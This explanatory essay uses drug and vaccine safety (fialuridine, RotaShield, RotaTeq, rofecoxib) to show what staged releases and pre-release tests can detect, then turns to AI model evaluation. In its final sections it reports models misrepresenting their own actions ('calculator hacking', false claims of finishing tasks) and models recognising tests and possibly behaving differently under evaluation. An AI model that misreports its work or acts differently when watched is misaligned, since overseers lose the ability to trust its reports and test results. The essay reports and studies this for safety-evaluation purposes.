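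### What the animals showed

Researchers had tested fialuridine on mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. Very large doses damaged the heart, bone marrow, kidneys and testes, but the Institute of Medicine found nothing that pointed to liver failure in people. Monkeys that took 25 mg per kilogram a day for a month, 100 times the highest dose in the 1993 trial, lost weight but showed no tissue damage. Some monkeys on much higher doses had small cavities in their liver cells, but those doses also killed several animals and damaged many other organs.

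When the 1993 trial began, only mice had taken the drug for six months. The monkey studies had lasted a month at most, less than half the time patients took to become seriously ill. Even if monkeys were as sensitive to the drug as people, these studies might have ended too soon to show the harm.

Two decades later, researchers found an animal test that could detect fialuridine's toxicity. In *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, Xu, Nishimura and colleagues (2014) used mice whose livers consisted mostly of human cells. The mice carried a gene that let the researchers kill the animals' own liver cells with a brief drug treatment, and transplanted human cells then grew in their place. The mice did not reject the human cells because they had almost no immune system.

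The researchers gave 400 mg of fialuridine per kilogram a day to 15 of these mice and to 12 with ordinary mouse livers. The ordinary mice stayed healthy for two weeks. By the third day, all the mice with human liver cells were lethargic and several had jaundice. One died, and the researchers stopped treatment on the fourth day. The mice with human liver cells had about five times as much lactic acid in their blood as the ordinary mice, and those with the most human liver tissue had the highest levels. Under the microscope, only the human parts of the livers showed damage.

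At lower doses the harm was milder. The lowest dose, 2.5 mg per kilogram for two weeks, was ten times the highest dose in the 1993 trial, but roughly equal to it after the usual adjustment for body size. It still raised liver enzymes and lactic acid. As a check, the researchers gave other mice sofosbuvir, a related hepatitis C drug that does not harm human livers, and found no damage.

This is strong evidence that fialuridine poisons human liver cells directly, even without hepatitis B. Studies of cells in a dish support this. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* reports that the drug was at least 20 times as toxic to human liver cells as to rat ones. One proposed reason is that human mitochondria have a protein that carries fialuridine inside, and rodent mitochondria don't. That would not explain why tests in dogs and monkeys also failed to reveal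 the toxicity.

The study is weaker evidence that tests in such mice would detect the toxicity of the next drug of this kind. Xu and colleagues knew which organ to examine and what to measure, and they tested only one drug known to be toxic and one known to be safe. The mice also matched the patients less closely than the paper suggests. At the highest dose, their ALT was 11 times that of ordinary mice, whereas the patients' ALT barely changed. Tests in mice without a working immune system also cannot reveal harms that the immune system causes.

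### Did anyone miss a warning?

Four groups reviewed the trials and reached different conclusions. An NIH panel called the deaths "an unavoidable accident", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994). The Institute of Medicine also found no negligence and judged the patients' care excellent. The FDA sent warning letters accusing the investigators and companies of breaking reporting and protocol rules. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (1993) said the deaths were preventable and accused Lilly of a cover-up.

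Much of the dispute is about how to read the earlier trials. An FDA task force counted ten patients with liver or pancreas problems during those trials or within six months of their last dose. The investigators had explained each case separately, without blaming fialuridine for any. The task force wanted sponsors to add such cases together and to assume that the drug was responsible unless they could show otherwise. It did not try to decide whether anyone should have predicted the deaths.

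The Institute of Medicine agreed that sponsors should report the cases together but rejected the assumption that the drug had caused them. People with AIDS or cancer often get worse whatever they take, so this assumption would make almost any drug for them look dangerous. The Institute also objected that the task force had counted enzyme flares as liver damage, although the patients who died had hardly any rise in enzymes.

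The Institute assumed that 10 to 20% of the HIV patients would die each year without the drug. At that rate, two to four of the 43 patients in the two-week trial would die within six months, and three did, so the total was not unusual. But all three were among the four patients who had taken a second course, a group in which the same rate predicts fewer than one death. These four may have been sicker than the rest, and the autopsies did not find the pattern later seen in 1993. Still, most patients in the 1993 trial were also about to take fialuridine for a second time, so the deaths were a reason to start with fewer patients, though not proof that the drug was lethal.

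Public Citizen put more weight on a study that Lilly ran in Indianapolis in March 1993, in which 16 healthy volunteers took small doses. After two doses of 5 mg, one volunteer's liver enzymes rose severalfold. He did not have hepatitis B, so the rise could not be a flare of that disease. Public Citizen argued that Lilly should have stopped the NIH trial by early April, when three of the five patients who later died had not yet started treatment. It also said that Lilly did not tell the FDA about the volunteer until 27 July, although the rules required a report within ten days.

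The Institute of Medicine replied that the volunteer had no symptoms and had taken only 10 mg in total, while earlier patients had tolerated between 100 and more than 1,000 mg. His reaction also looked different from the later deaths, in which enzymes hardly rose, so it may have had a different cause. Public Citizen's complaint about reporting is harder to dismiss, because the NIH doctors were treating every enzyme rise as a possible sign of success, and a rise in someone without the virus could have made them reconsider.

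### Starting fewer patients at once

The Institute of Medicine recommended at least six months of follow-up for drugs that may alter DNA, but doubted that its recommendations would have prevented the deaths. The 1992 trial had already followed patients for six months. That was long enough to record patient 4D's death, but the doctors did not learn from the follow-up what had caused it.

It also recommended that researchers consider, before a long trial, whether they know enough to enrol many patients at once. This recommendation might have done more than the other. The 1993 trial accidentally showed the benefit of waiting. Five of the 15 patients started in June, about two months after the others. When the trial stopped, they had taken fialuridine for less than a month and none had symptoms.

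If the NIH doctors had started with two or three patients, they would probably have seen at least one case of liver failure, since seven of the ten early starters developed it. But to protect the rest, they would have had to wait more than three months before enrolling anyone else. The ten-day head start that one critic proposed for the Rennes trial would have been too short to reveal the harm.

Staged exposure kept fialuridine from reaching the market, where far more people with hepatitis B might have taken it for months. But five trial patients died, and the danger became clear only after treatment had lasted more than two months. Adding hundreds of patients to the two-week trial, with the same four weeks of follow-up, would probably not have revealed it.

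## What a small group can reveal, and how long it takes

A rare harm, unlike fialuridine's slow toxicity, is easier to find in a larger group. Simple arithmetic shows what a group of a given size can reveal in a given time.

### The chance of seeing one case

Suppose a harm affects a share p of the people who use a product, and cases occur independently. Each user has probability 1 − p of being unharmed, so the probability that a cohort of n people contains no cases is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one case is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

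If a harm affects 1 person in 10,000, a cohort of 1,000 has about a 9.5% chance of including a case. The developer needs about 30,000 people for a 95% chance. Few drug makers test that many. In the European sample, new standard medicines were tested in a median of 1,708 people. Testing that many gives an 82% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 harm at least once, but only a 16% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 harm.

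Researchers can use the same formula to estimate how common a harm could still be when a cohort has no cases. If (1 − p)^n equals 0.05, then p is close to 3/n. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if none of n people suffers the harm, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/n. At any higher rate, a cohort of that size would have contained a case more than 95% of the time.

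*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published reports on keyhole surgery of the appendix and gallbladder. None of the reports mentioned a patient dying or losing a limb because the surgeon damaged a major blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the study. These are the highest rates compatible with the data, not the most likely ones.

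The rule is accurate for groups of more than about 30 and still close for 20, where it gives an upper limit of 15% and the exact figure is 14%. For very small groups, its limit is too high. For the six volunteers in Rennes who took 20 mg of BIA 10-2474 a day without serious harm, the rule gives an upper limit of 50%, while the exact figure is 39%. Even so, a reaction that affects one person in three would occur in none of the six about 9% of the time.

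A low upper limit on the rate of harm can still mean many injuries if a product has enough users. If 30,000 people use a chatbot without a case of harm, the true rate could still be 1 in 10,000. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive, cited by internet ethics specialist Irina Raicu. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 80,000 of them would be harmed.

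These calculations assume that somebody recognises every case. If doctors recognise only half, a cohort of 1,000 is only as informative as one of 500. The cohort must also resemble the eventual users, or its rate may not apply to them.

### Latency and person-weeks

A four-week stage will miss a harm that begins in the ninth week of use, however large the cohort. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one case for different cohort sizes and lengths of follow-up. It assumes the harm affects 1 user in 1,000, with cases spread evenly over weeks 9 to 16.

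| People in the cohort | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks | 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 39% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Beyond eight weeks, a developer can compensate for shorter follow-up by enlarging the cohort. Watching 2,000 people for 12 weeks gives the same chance of seeing the harm as watching 1,000 for 16 weeks.

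Researchers often measure exposure in person-weeks, the number of people multiplied by the weeks each was exposed. This is a fair measure only if every week of use carries the same risk. Cohorts of 3,000 people watched for 4 weeks, 1,000 watched for 12 weeks and 750 watched for 16 weeks all provide 12,000 person-weeks, but in the example above their chances of showing the harm are 0%, 39% and 53%. When risk rises with time, a developer also needs to report how many people reached each week of use.

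### What the drug guideline requires

The detection formula helps explain why ICH E1, the international guideline on long-term drugs, asks for at least 300 people treated for six months and 100 for a year. The guideline's European text, *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (European Medicines Agency, 1995), says the six-month group should usually number 300 to 600, in order to reveal delayed harms that affect between 0.5% and 5% of patients. A group of 300 has a 95% chance of showing a harm that affects 1 in 100 people, and a group of 600 has the same chance of showing one that affects 1 in 200. By the rule of three, if 100 people take the drug for a year without a serious reaction, the true rate is probably no higher than 3%. The guideline calls this reasonable assurance, but states that the choice of 100 is largely a judgement that also reflects practical limits.

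The numbers are also based on evidence that most side effects first appear within a few months, although the guideline describes that evidence as incomplete. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. It calls for larger or longer trials if animal studies or similar drugs suggest a late harm, if the drug's benefit is small, or if the drug might cause more cases of an already common illness. Most of these exceptions help only when somebody already suspects a particular harm.

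The guideline also warns that studies of long treatment often lack a control group, a similar group of people who do not receive the drug. Without one, researchers may see a harm but be unable to tell whether the drug caused it.

### Telling a harm from the background rate

One case can be enough to raise concern if the harm almost never occurs without the product. But most serious harms, including heart attacks and depression, also occur at some background rate in people who never used the product, so researchers have to show that users suffer them more often than a comparison group does.

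Detecting a harm that also occurs without the product takes many more people. If the harm had no background rate, 3,000 people would give a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 harm. But if 0.1% of people suffer the harm anyway and the product doubles the rate to 0.2%, a trial needs about 23,500 people in each arm, or 47,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling (80% power). This assumes a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none.

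With 23,500 people per arm, researchers expect about 23 or 24 cases in the comparison group and 47 among users. Chance typically shifts the difference between the two counts by about eight, so the expected gap of more than 23 stands out. With 3,000 people per arm, they expect three cases in the comparison group and six among users. Chance typically shifts that difference by three, which is as large as the expected gap.

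Figures from ChatGPT show how hard it is to attribute individual cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Among 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, with some overlap.

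If OpenAI gave a new model to 10,000 typical users for a week, it should expect about seven to show signs of psychosis or mania and 15 to indicate suicidal plans, even if the model was no more harmful than the old one. One tragic case among them would deserve investigation but would not show that the new model was worse.

The percentages also do not show how many crises ChatGPT causes. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, and people in crisis may turn to a chatbot for help. The percentages are not true background rates either, because everyone counted was using ChatGPT. OpenAI can use the rate under an old model as a baseline for a new one, but researchers need a comparison group that does not use chatbots to learn whether chatbots cause crises at all.

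Detection errors make the comparison harder. If a detector found all seven people with signs of psychosis or mania but also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest, it would add ten false cases. OpenAI accepts some false positives because a stricter detector would miss more real cases. It also warns that small changes in measurement can noticeably alter its estimates, so a rise from one month to the next could come from a change in the detector. An A/B test that applies the same detector to both versions at the same time avoids this problem.

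With the same power as before, an A/B test would need about 34,000 users per arm to detect a doubling from 0.07%, and about 2.4 million per arm to detect a 10% increase. Unlike a drug maker, a company with hundreds of millions of users can run a test that large, but it would no longer be exposing a small group. A 10% increase is still worth finding, since across all of ChatGPT's users it would mean 56,000 more people showing these signs each week.

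### RotaShield: a rare harm among ordinary cases

In August 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The vaccine occasionally caused intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into the next. Between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000 infants develop intussusception from other causes in their first year.

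*Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, from the US public health agency CDC, reports that before licensing, 27 trials of several rotavirus vaccines had found intussusception in 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. The rate was more than twice as high with a vaccine, but six cases were too few to show that the difference wasn't due to chance. If the vaccines were harmless, at least five of the six cases would still occur in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time.

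Only about 7,000 infants received RotaShield itself in these early studies. CDC later estimated that it caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. At those rates, the chance of at least one extra case among 7,000 infants was between 50% and 75%, and researchers could not have told that case from one that would have happened without the vaccine.

The timing of the cases made the harm easier to confirm after licensing. The risk was 20 to 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose and three to seven times in the two weeks after the second. It was not elevated after the third dose, or once three weeks had passed after any dose. A trial looking for one extra case per 10,000 infants needs roughly 700,000 infants per arm if researchers count cases over a whole year. If all the extra cases fall within two weeks of vaccination and researchers count only those weeks, the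 trial needs roughly 100,000 per arm, because the count leaves out most ordinary cases. The shorter count works only if researchers know or correctly guess how soon after vaccination the harm appears.

None of the five early cases followed a first dose, so they did little to suggest the later pattern. The vaccine's leaflet still listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and CDC encouraged doctors to report any side effects. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* describes 15 cases between September 1998 and early July 1999. CDC recommended suspending vaccination and began two investigations. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield that October.

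### Looking at the data more than once

At the time, the drug company Merck was developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq. To test whether RotaTeq also caused intussusception, Merck ran a trial of about 70,000 infants, half of whom received a placebo. An independent committee checked the cases as they came in so that it could recommend stopping the trial early.

Repeated checks protect participants but raise the risk of a false alarm, because each check is another chance for bad luck to look like a harm. If researchers run one test at the 5% level on a harmless product, they have a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. If they test five times as data accumulate, and stop at the first apparent difference, the chance rises to about 14%. With ten tests it is about 19%.

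Checking results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm, so sequential tests require stronger evidence at each check. With five evenly spaced checks, for example, a threshold of about 1.6% at each check keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. Other versions set a very strict threshold early and relax it later, so they are less suitable for safety monitoring, where researchers want to react quickly to early harm.

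Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, explain the boundary that Merck used. The two groups were the same size, so if RotaTeq was harmless, each new case was equally likely to be in either. The chance that the first six cases would all be in the vaccine group was (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. The committee could recommend stopping whenever the chance of so many vaccine cases was 2.5% or less. The table shows the calculation of the first three stopping points, along with a stricter boundary that corrects for repeated checks.

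| Placebo cases so far | Vaccine cases needed to stop | Chance of a false alarm at this check alone | Vaccine cases needed under a stricter boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.6% | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.0% | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.9% | 11 |

Each check has at most a 2% chance of a false alarm, but a harmless vaccine has about a 3.5% chance of reaching at least one of the three original stopping points. Requiring one more case among vaccinated infants at each check reduces this to about 2%. It also means that if the vaccine is harmful, another infant falls ill before the trial stops.

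Merck deliberately left its boundary uncorrected to be cautious. It also set a separate boundary for cases within seven days of a dose, when RotaShield had been most dangerous. In simulations, the two boundaries together stopped 6% of trials of a harmless vaccine and 85 to 91% of trials of a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk, depending on which CDC study supplied the pattern. This seems a reasonable trade when the harm is serious and a false alarm mainly causes delay. Pausing an AI release is usually less disruptive than stopping a vaccine trial, so AI developers have even more reason to tolerate false alarms.

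Even this trial could not rule out a considerable increase in risk. Merck planned to enroll at least 60,000 infants, and up to 100,000 if the results were unclear. If the vaccine was harmless, it expected only eight cases among 60,000 infants within 42 days of a dose. The trial could succeed as long as the upper end of the 95% range for the relative risk (the rate among vaccinated infants divided by the rate among the others) was ten or less. Four cases in each group would have met that standard.

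The results were reassuring. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human–bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine*, the published report, gives 12 cases among 34,035 vaccinated infants and 15 among 34,003 on placebo within a year of the first dose. According to *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines*, later studies in several countries nonetheless found one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants given RotaTeq or a rival vaccine, Rotarix. The trials could not have detected a risk below 1 in 10,000. Health authorities continued to recommend both vaccines because the benefits were much greater than the risk.

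### Rofecoxib: a common harm that trials missed

Rofecoxib, a Merck painkiller sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. These are much more common than intussusception, so the background rate was a larger obstacle to detecting the harm than rarity was. Sandra Kweder (2004), a senior FDA official, told a US Senate committee that about 5,000 patients had taken the drug before its approval in May 1999, with no sign of increased risk.

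After approval, Merck compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. More patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group, because a placebo would have left patients in pain, so researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from rofecoxib causing heart attacks and how much from naproxen preventing them. ICH E1 had warned that comparing two active drugs does not reveal the background rate.

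*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports on a later trial that did include a placebo. The three-year study tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel in 2,586 patients. Blood clots caused heart attacks, strokes or related problems in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, so the drug roughly doubled the risk. The trial had no formal stopping rule, but its safety board and steering committee recommended ending it in September 2004, two months early. Merck then withdrew the drug worldwide.

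Researchers need about 3,450 patient-years in each group to detect a difference of that size with 80% power. The trial had 3,059 patient-years on rofecoxib and 3,327 on placebo. To reach 3,450 before approval, the 5,000 patients would each have had to take the drug for more than eight months, alongside a comparison group of similar size.

An earlier analysis pooled 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients and over 14,000 patient-years, and found no significant increase in risk compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. Patients spent about half a year in these trials on average, and Bresalier and colleagues suggest that the shorter treatment may explain the difference. Only part of the pooled data came from comparisons with placebo, so the total also overstates how well the analysis could detect the harm.

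Researchers disputed whether the risk took time to develop. Bresalier and colleagues concluded that it became apparent after 18 months. Before then, 22 patients on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo had an event, compared with 24 and 6 afterwards. But most of the change came from the placebo group, whose rate fell from 1.13 to 0.38 per 100 patient-years, while the rate with rofecoxib rose only from 1.33 to 1.71. The early data were also compatible with anything from a 36% lower risk to slightly more than double the risk, so they did not show that the drug was safe for 18 months.

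In 2006, the journal corrected the article. Physician's First Watch (2006), a medical news service from the same publisher, reported that the journal's statistical consultant thought the data did not establish that a shorter course was safe. Merck stood by the 18-month figure. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (Baron and colleagues, 2008), the trial's final analysis, counted heart attacks, strokes and certain deaths, and included at least a year of follow-up after treatment for most patients. There were 59 events with rofecoxib and 34 with placebo, and the relative risk did not change much over time. The data fit an early rise in risk that lasts for a year after treatment ends, but the numbers are too small to show when the risk begins and ends, as Baron said in a passage quoted by MDedge.

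Rofecoxib is therefore weaker evidence for a long latency than it first seemed. Earlier trials may have missed the harm mainly because they had too few events and too few comparisons with placebo. The drug was sold for more than five years, and David Graham, an FDA safety official, estimated that 88,000 to 139,000 Americans had additional heart attacks and strokes, according to PBS.

### Enrolling people at higher risk

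Bruce Psaty (2004), an epidemiologist who also testified to the Senate committee, argued that the drug's biology had given researchers reason to suspect a risk to the heart. He wanted large, long-term trials early in the approval process. Researchers can make such trials smaller by enrolling people who are more likely to suffer the harm.

Suppose a drug doubles everyone's risk. To detect the increase, a trial needs about 23,500 people per arm if their background rate is 0.1%, but only about 2,300 if it is 1%. The drug would cause about 23 extra cases in either trial. The smaller trial may finish sooner and so prevent more injuries after release, but each person given the drug faces ten times the added risk, 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

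Whether enrolling high-risk people helps depends on how the harm works. If a product multiplies an existing risk, enrolling them produces more extra cases. If it adds the same risk for everyone, the extra cases are easier to detect among low-risk people, who have fewer cases to begin with. Merck gave infants their first dose of RotaTeq at 6 to 12 weeks of age, partly because intussusception is uncommon then.

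High-risk people may also react differently from everyone else. In the rofecoxib trial, patients with a history of heart disease had 9.6 times the risk on the drug as on placebo, compared with 1.6 times for other patients. But fewer than one in ten participants had such a history, and the 95% range for the larger figure ran from 1.4 to 416. The difference could have been due to chance. The trial excluded people with a recent heart attack or stroke, which protected them during the study but left doctors with less evidence about how the drug would affect them.

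A chatbot developer faces a similar choice, because a trial among people with a history of psychosis could reveal a harmful effect with fewer participants but would deliberately expose those whom the chatbot might hurt most. OpenAI tests its models before release without exposing anyone, using conversations selected because they are likely to produce bad answers. This reveals more failures, but OpenAI cautions that the failure rates do not represent ordinary use.

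## What pre-release tests of AI models miss

AI developers can test a model on thousands of conversations without exposing anyone to it, but the results don't reliably predict what happens after release. Test sets contain far fewer prompts than real use does, and those prompts are not typical of what people write. Models can often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested. Most test conversations are also too short to show how a user and a model change each other. Researchers have partly solved these problems, but no test on text alone can show how months of use affect a person.

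### Too few prompts

A typical safety test uses hundreds or thousands of prompts, while widely used models answer billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). By the rule of three, a model that answers 1,000 typical prompts without a failure could still fail on up to 3 million in a billion such prompts.

Jones and colleagues found a way to learn more from tests that a model passes. A model's answers vary at random, so a prompt that it nearly always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. The researchers define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a nerve agent. A pass-or-fail test can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero, because the model will almost certainly pass in both cases.

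Generating thousands of answers to every prompt would take a lot of computation. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so in most experiments the researchers instead calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

They then estimate how high the elicitation probability gets among the most dangerous prompts. The tail quantile Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Q(100) is the threshold for the top 1% of prompts, and Q(100,000) is the threshold for the top 0.001%. The worst of 100,000 prompts will usually have an elicitation probability near Q(100,000), but a developer who has tested only 1,000 prompts cannot measure Q(100,000) directly and has to extrapolate.

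For this, Jones and colleagues use what they call the Gumbel-tail method. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. In many kinds of data, the most extreme values follow one of three known patterns, and the researchers assume that these scores follow the one called Gumbel. If so, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

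Here S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to prompts rarer than any they have tested.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, the tenth-highest is 1 in 100 million, and the eight between them fall on the line joining those two points. With natural logarithms, the line is log S = −3.32ψ − 14.28. To forecast the worst of 100,000 prompts, the developer sets S to 1/100,000, whose logarithm is −11.51. Solving for ψ gives −0.83, an elicitation probability of 1 in 10.

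| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

In this invented example, the worst of 1,000 prompts gets a harmful answer one time in 10,000, the worst of 10,000 prompts one time in 100, and the worst of 100,000 prompts one time in 10. A developer who generated one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly see no harm. But a user who happened to send the worst of 100,000 prompts ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

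A released model can also give a harmful answer even if no single prompt is especially dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk.

To check the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the highest elicitation probability in much larger samples. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close.

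Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give developers false confidence. The Gumbel-tail method was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The average error across all settings was about fiftyfold, so the forecasts outside the tenfold range must typically have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Many of these errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average gap between forecast and truth was less than two percentage points.

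The forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both from one pool in their experiments. In real use, the two can differ, because attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from past use or from a small beta release, so the first cohort of a staged release could also supply test prompts. Their largest simulated release had 500,000 prompts, so it is not known whether the trend stays linear for billions of prompts.

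A developer also has to name a behaviour before forecasting it. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) has the same requirement but needs fewer answers per prompt. Researchers alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample its answers, and then correct mathematically for the alteration.

### Unrepresentative prompts

OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts show what a determined user might get out of a model, but they can miss changes in ordinary use. On the prompts about extremism, four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 all had a failure rate of 0.0%. In real ChatGPT conversations, the rate of extremist content varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

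In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with a model that is not yet out. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe five steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. In each, they pick one of the user's messages and delete everything after it.
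2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Other AI models, acting as graders, check each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share they flag becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

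The team applied this method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The graders tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task.

The simulation was good at forecasting whether a problem would get better or worse when the change was large. OpenAI had results from both the simulation and its difficult prompts for 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six errors came from the extremism set, whose score never changed. For smaller changes, the difficult prompts were right in 9 of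 14 cases and the simulation in 8, which is not much better than chance.

The simulation forecast the exact rates for GPT-5.4 no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, although the team had predicted that it would do better. It came closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Many rates barely moved between the two models, which made the assumption hard to beat. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation came closer in 8 of those. But OpenAI could identify those categories only after the release, so this result is of limited help in deciding beforehand which forecasts to trust.

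OpenAI also revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model came out, because it had improved the simulation. The team had not yet looked at the real results, so the test was still fair, but the revised forecasts were not strictly pre-release forecasts.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, down from 11 with the previous model. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The resulting rates should have matched those in real use, but they differed for calculator hacking and most of the other categories with large errors. The main problem was therefore the simulation's software rather than a change in what users wrote. Without that problem, the largest error in any category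 would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed what it thinks was the main fault.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the automated audit works. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI knows of in these releases. The audit found it when the team later simulated the release of GPT-5.1. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the audit found in hindsight.

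Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can act. An unreleased model with access to live systems might leak data or delete files during the test, causing the harm the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore has another AI model simulate the responses of websites and other software. At first, a judge model that compared real and simulated coding sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulating model more material, including the original session and a copy of the code, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

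Outside researchers cannot access private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on a public collection called WildChat. Its contributors agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). This is close enough for an outside group to make a rough check. The forecasts were much worse for misbehaviour that involved using tools and carrying out long tasks, which people rarely asked chatbots to do in 2023.

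### Models that recognise tests

A safety test can mislead if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. In the same way, a speed camera understates how fast people drive because drivers slow down when they see it.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked them which were tests. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models.

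Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in three ways, using GPT-5.2. The table's last column gives the range across several tests of scheming, cheating, coding and question answering.

| Measure | Real ChatGPT use | Deployment simulation | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classed the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
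| The reasoning discussed how somebody would grade or monitor the model | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations contain few of these clues because real users wrote the prompts.

However, this comparison was easy for the simulation because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. Before a real release, the new model has to continue an older model's conversations. Li and colleagues found that a model's style leaves traces that affect how test-like a conversation looks, and that these traces remained even after another model rewrote up to nine messages at the end.

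OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) raises more doubt. It reports a later simulation that replayed 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions. Astra committed 34 serious violations and Sol committed 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer violations than Sol. Test recognition therefore probably does not explain the whole improvement, unless Astra often recognised a test without saying so in its reasoning.

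AI models may be able to distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the model's internal activity.

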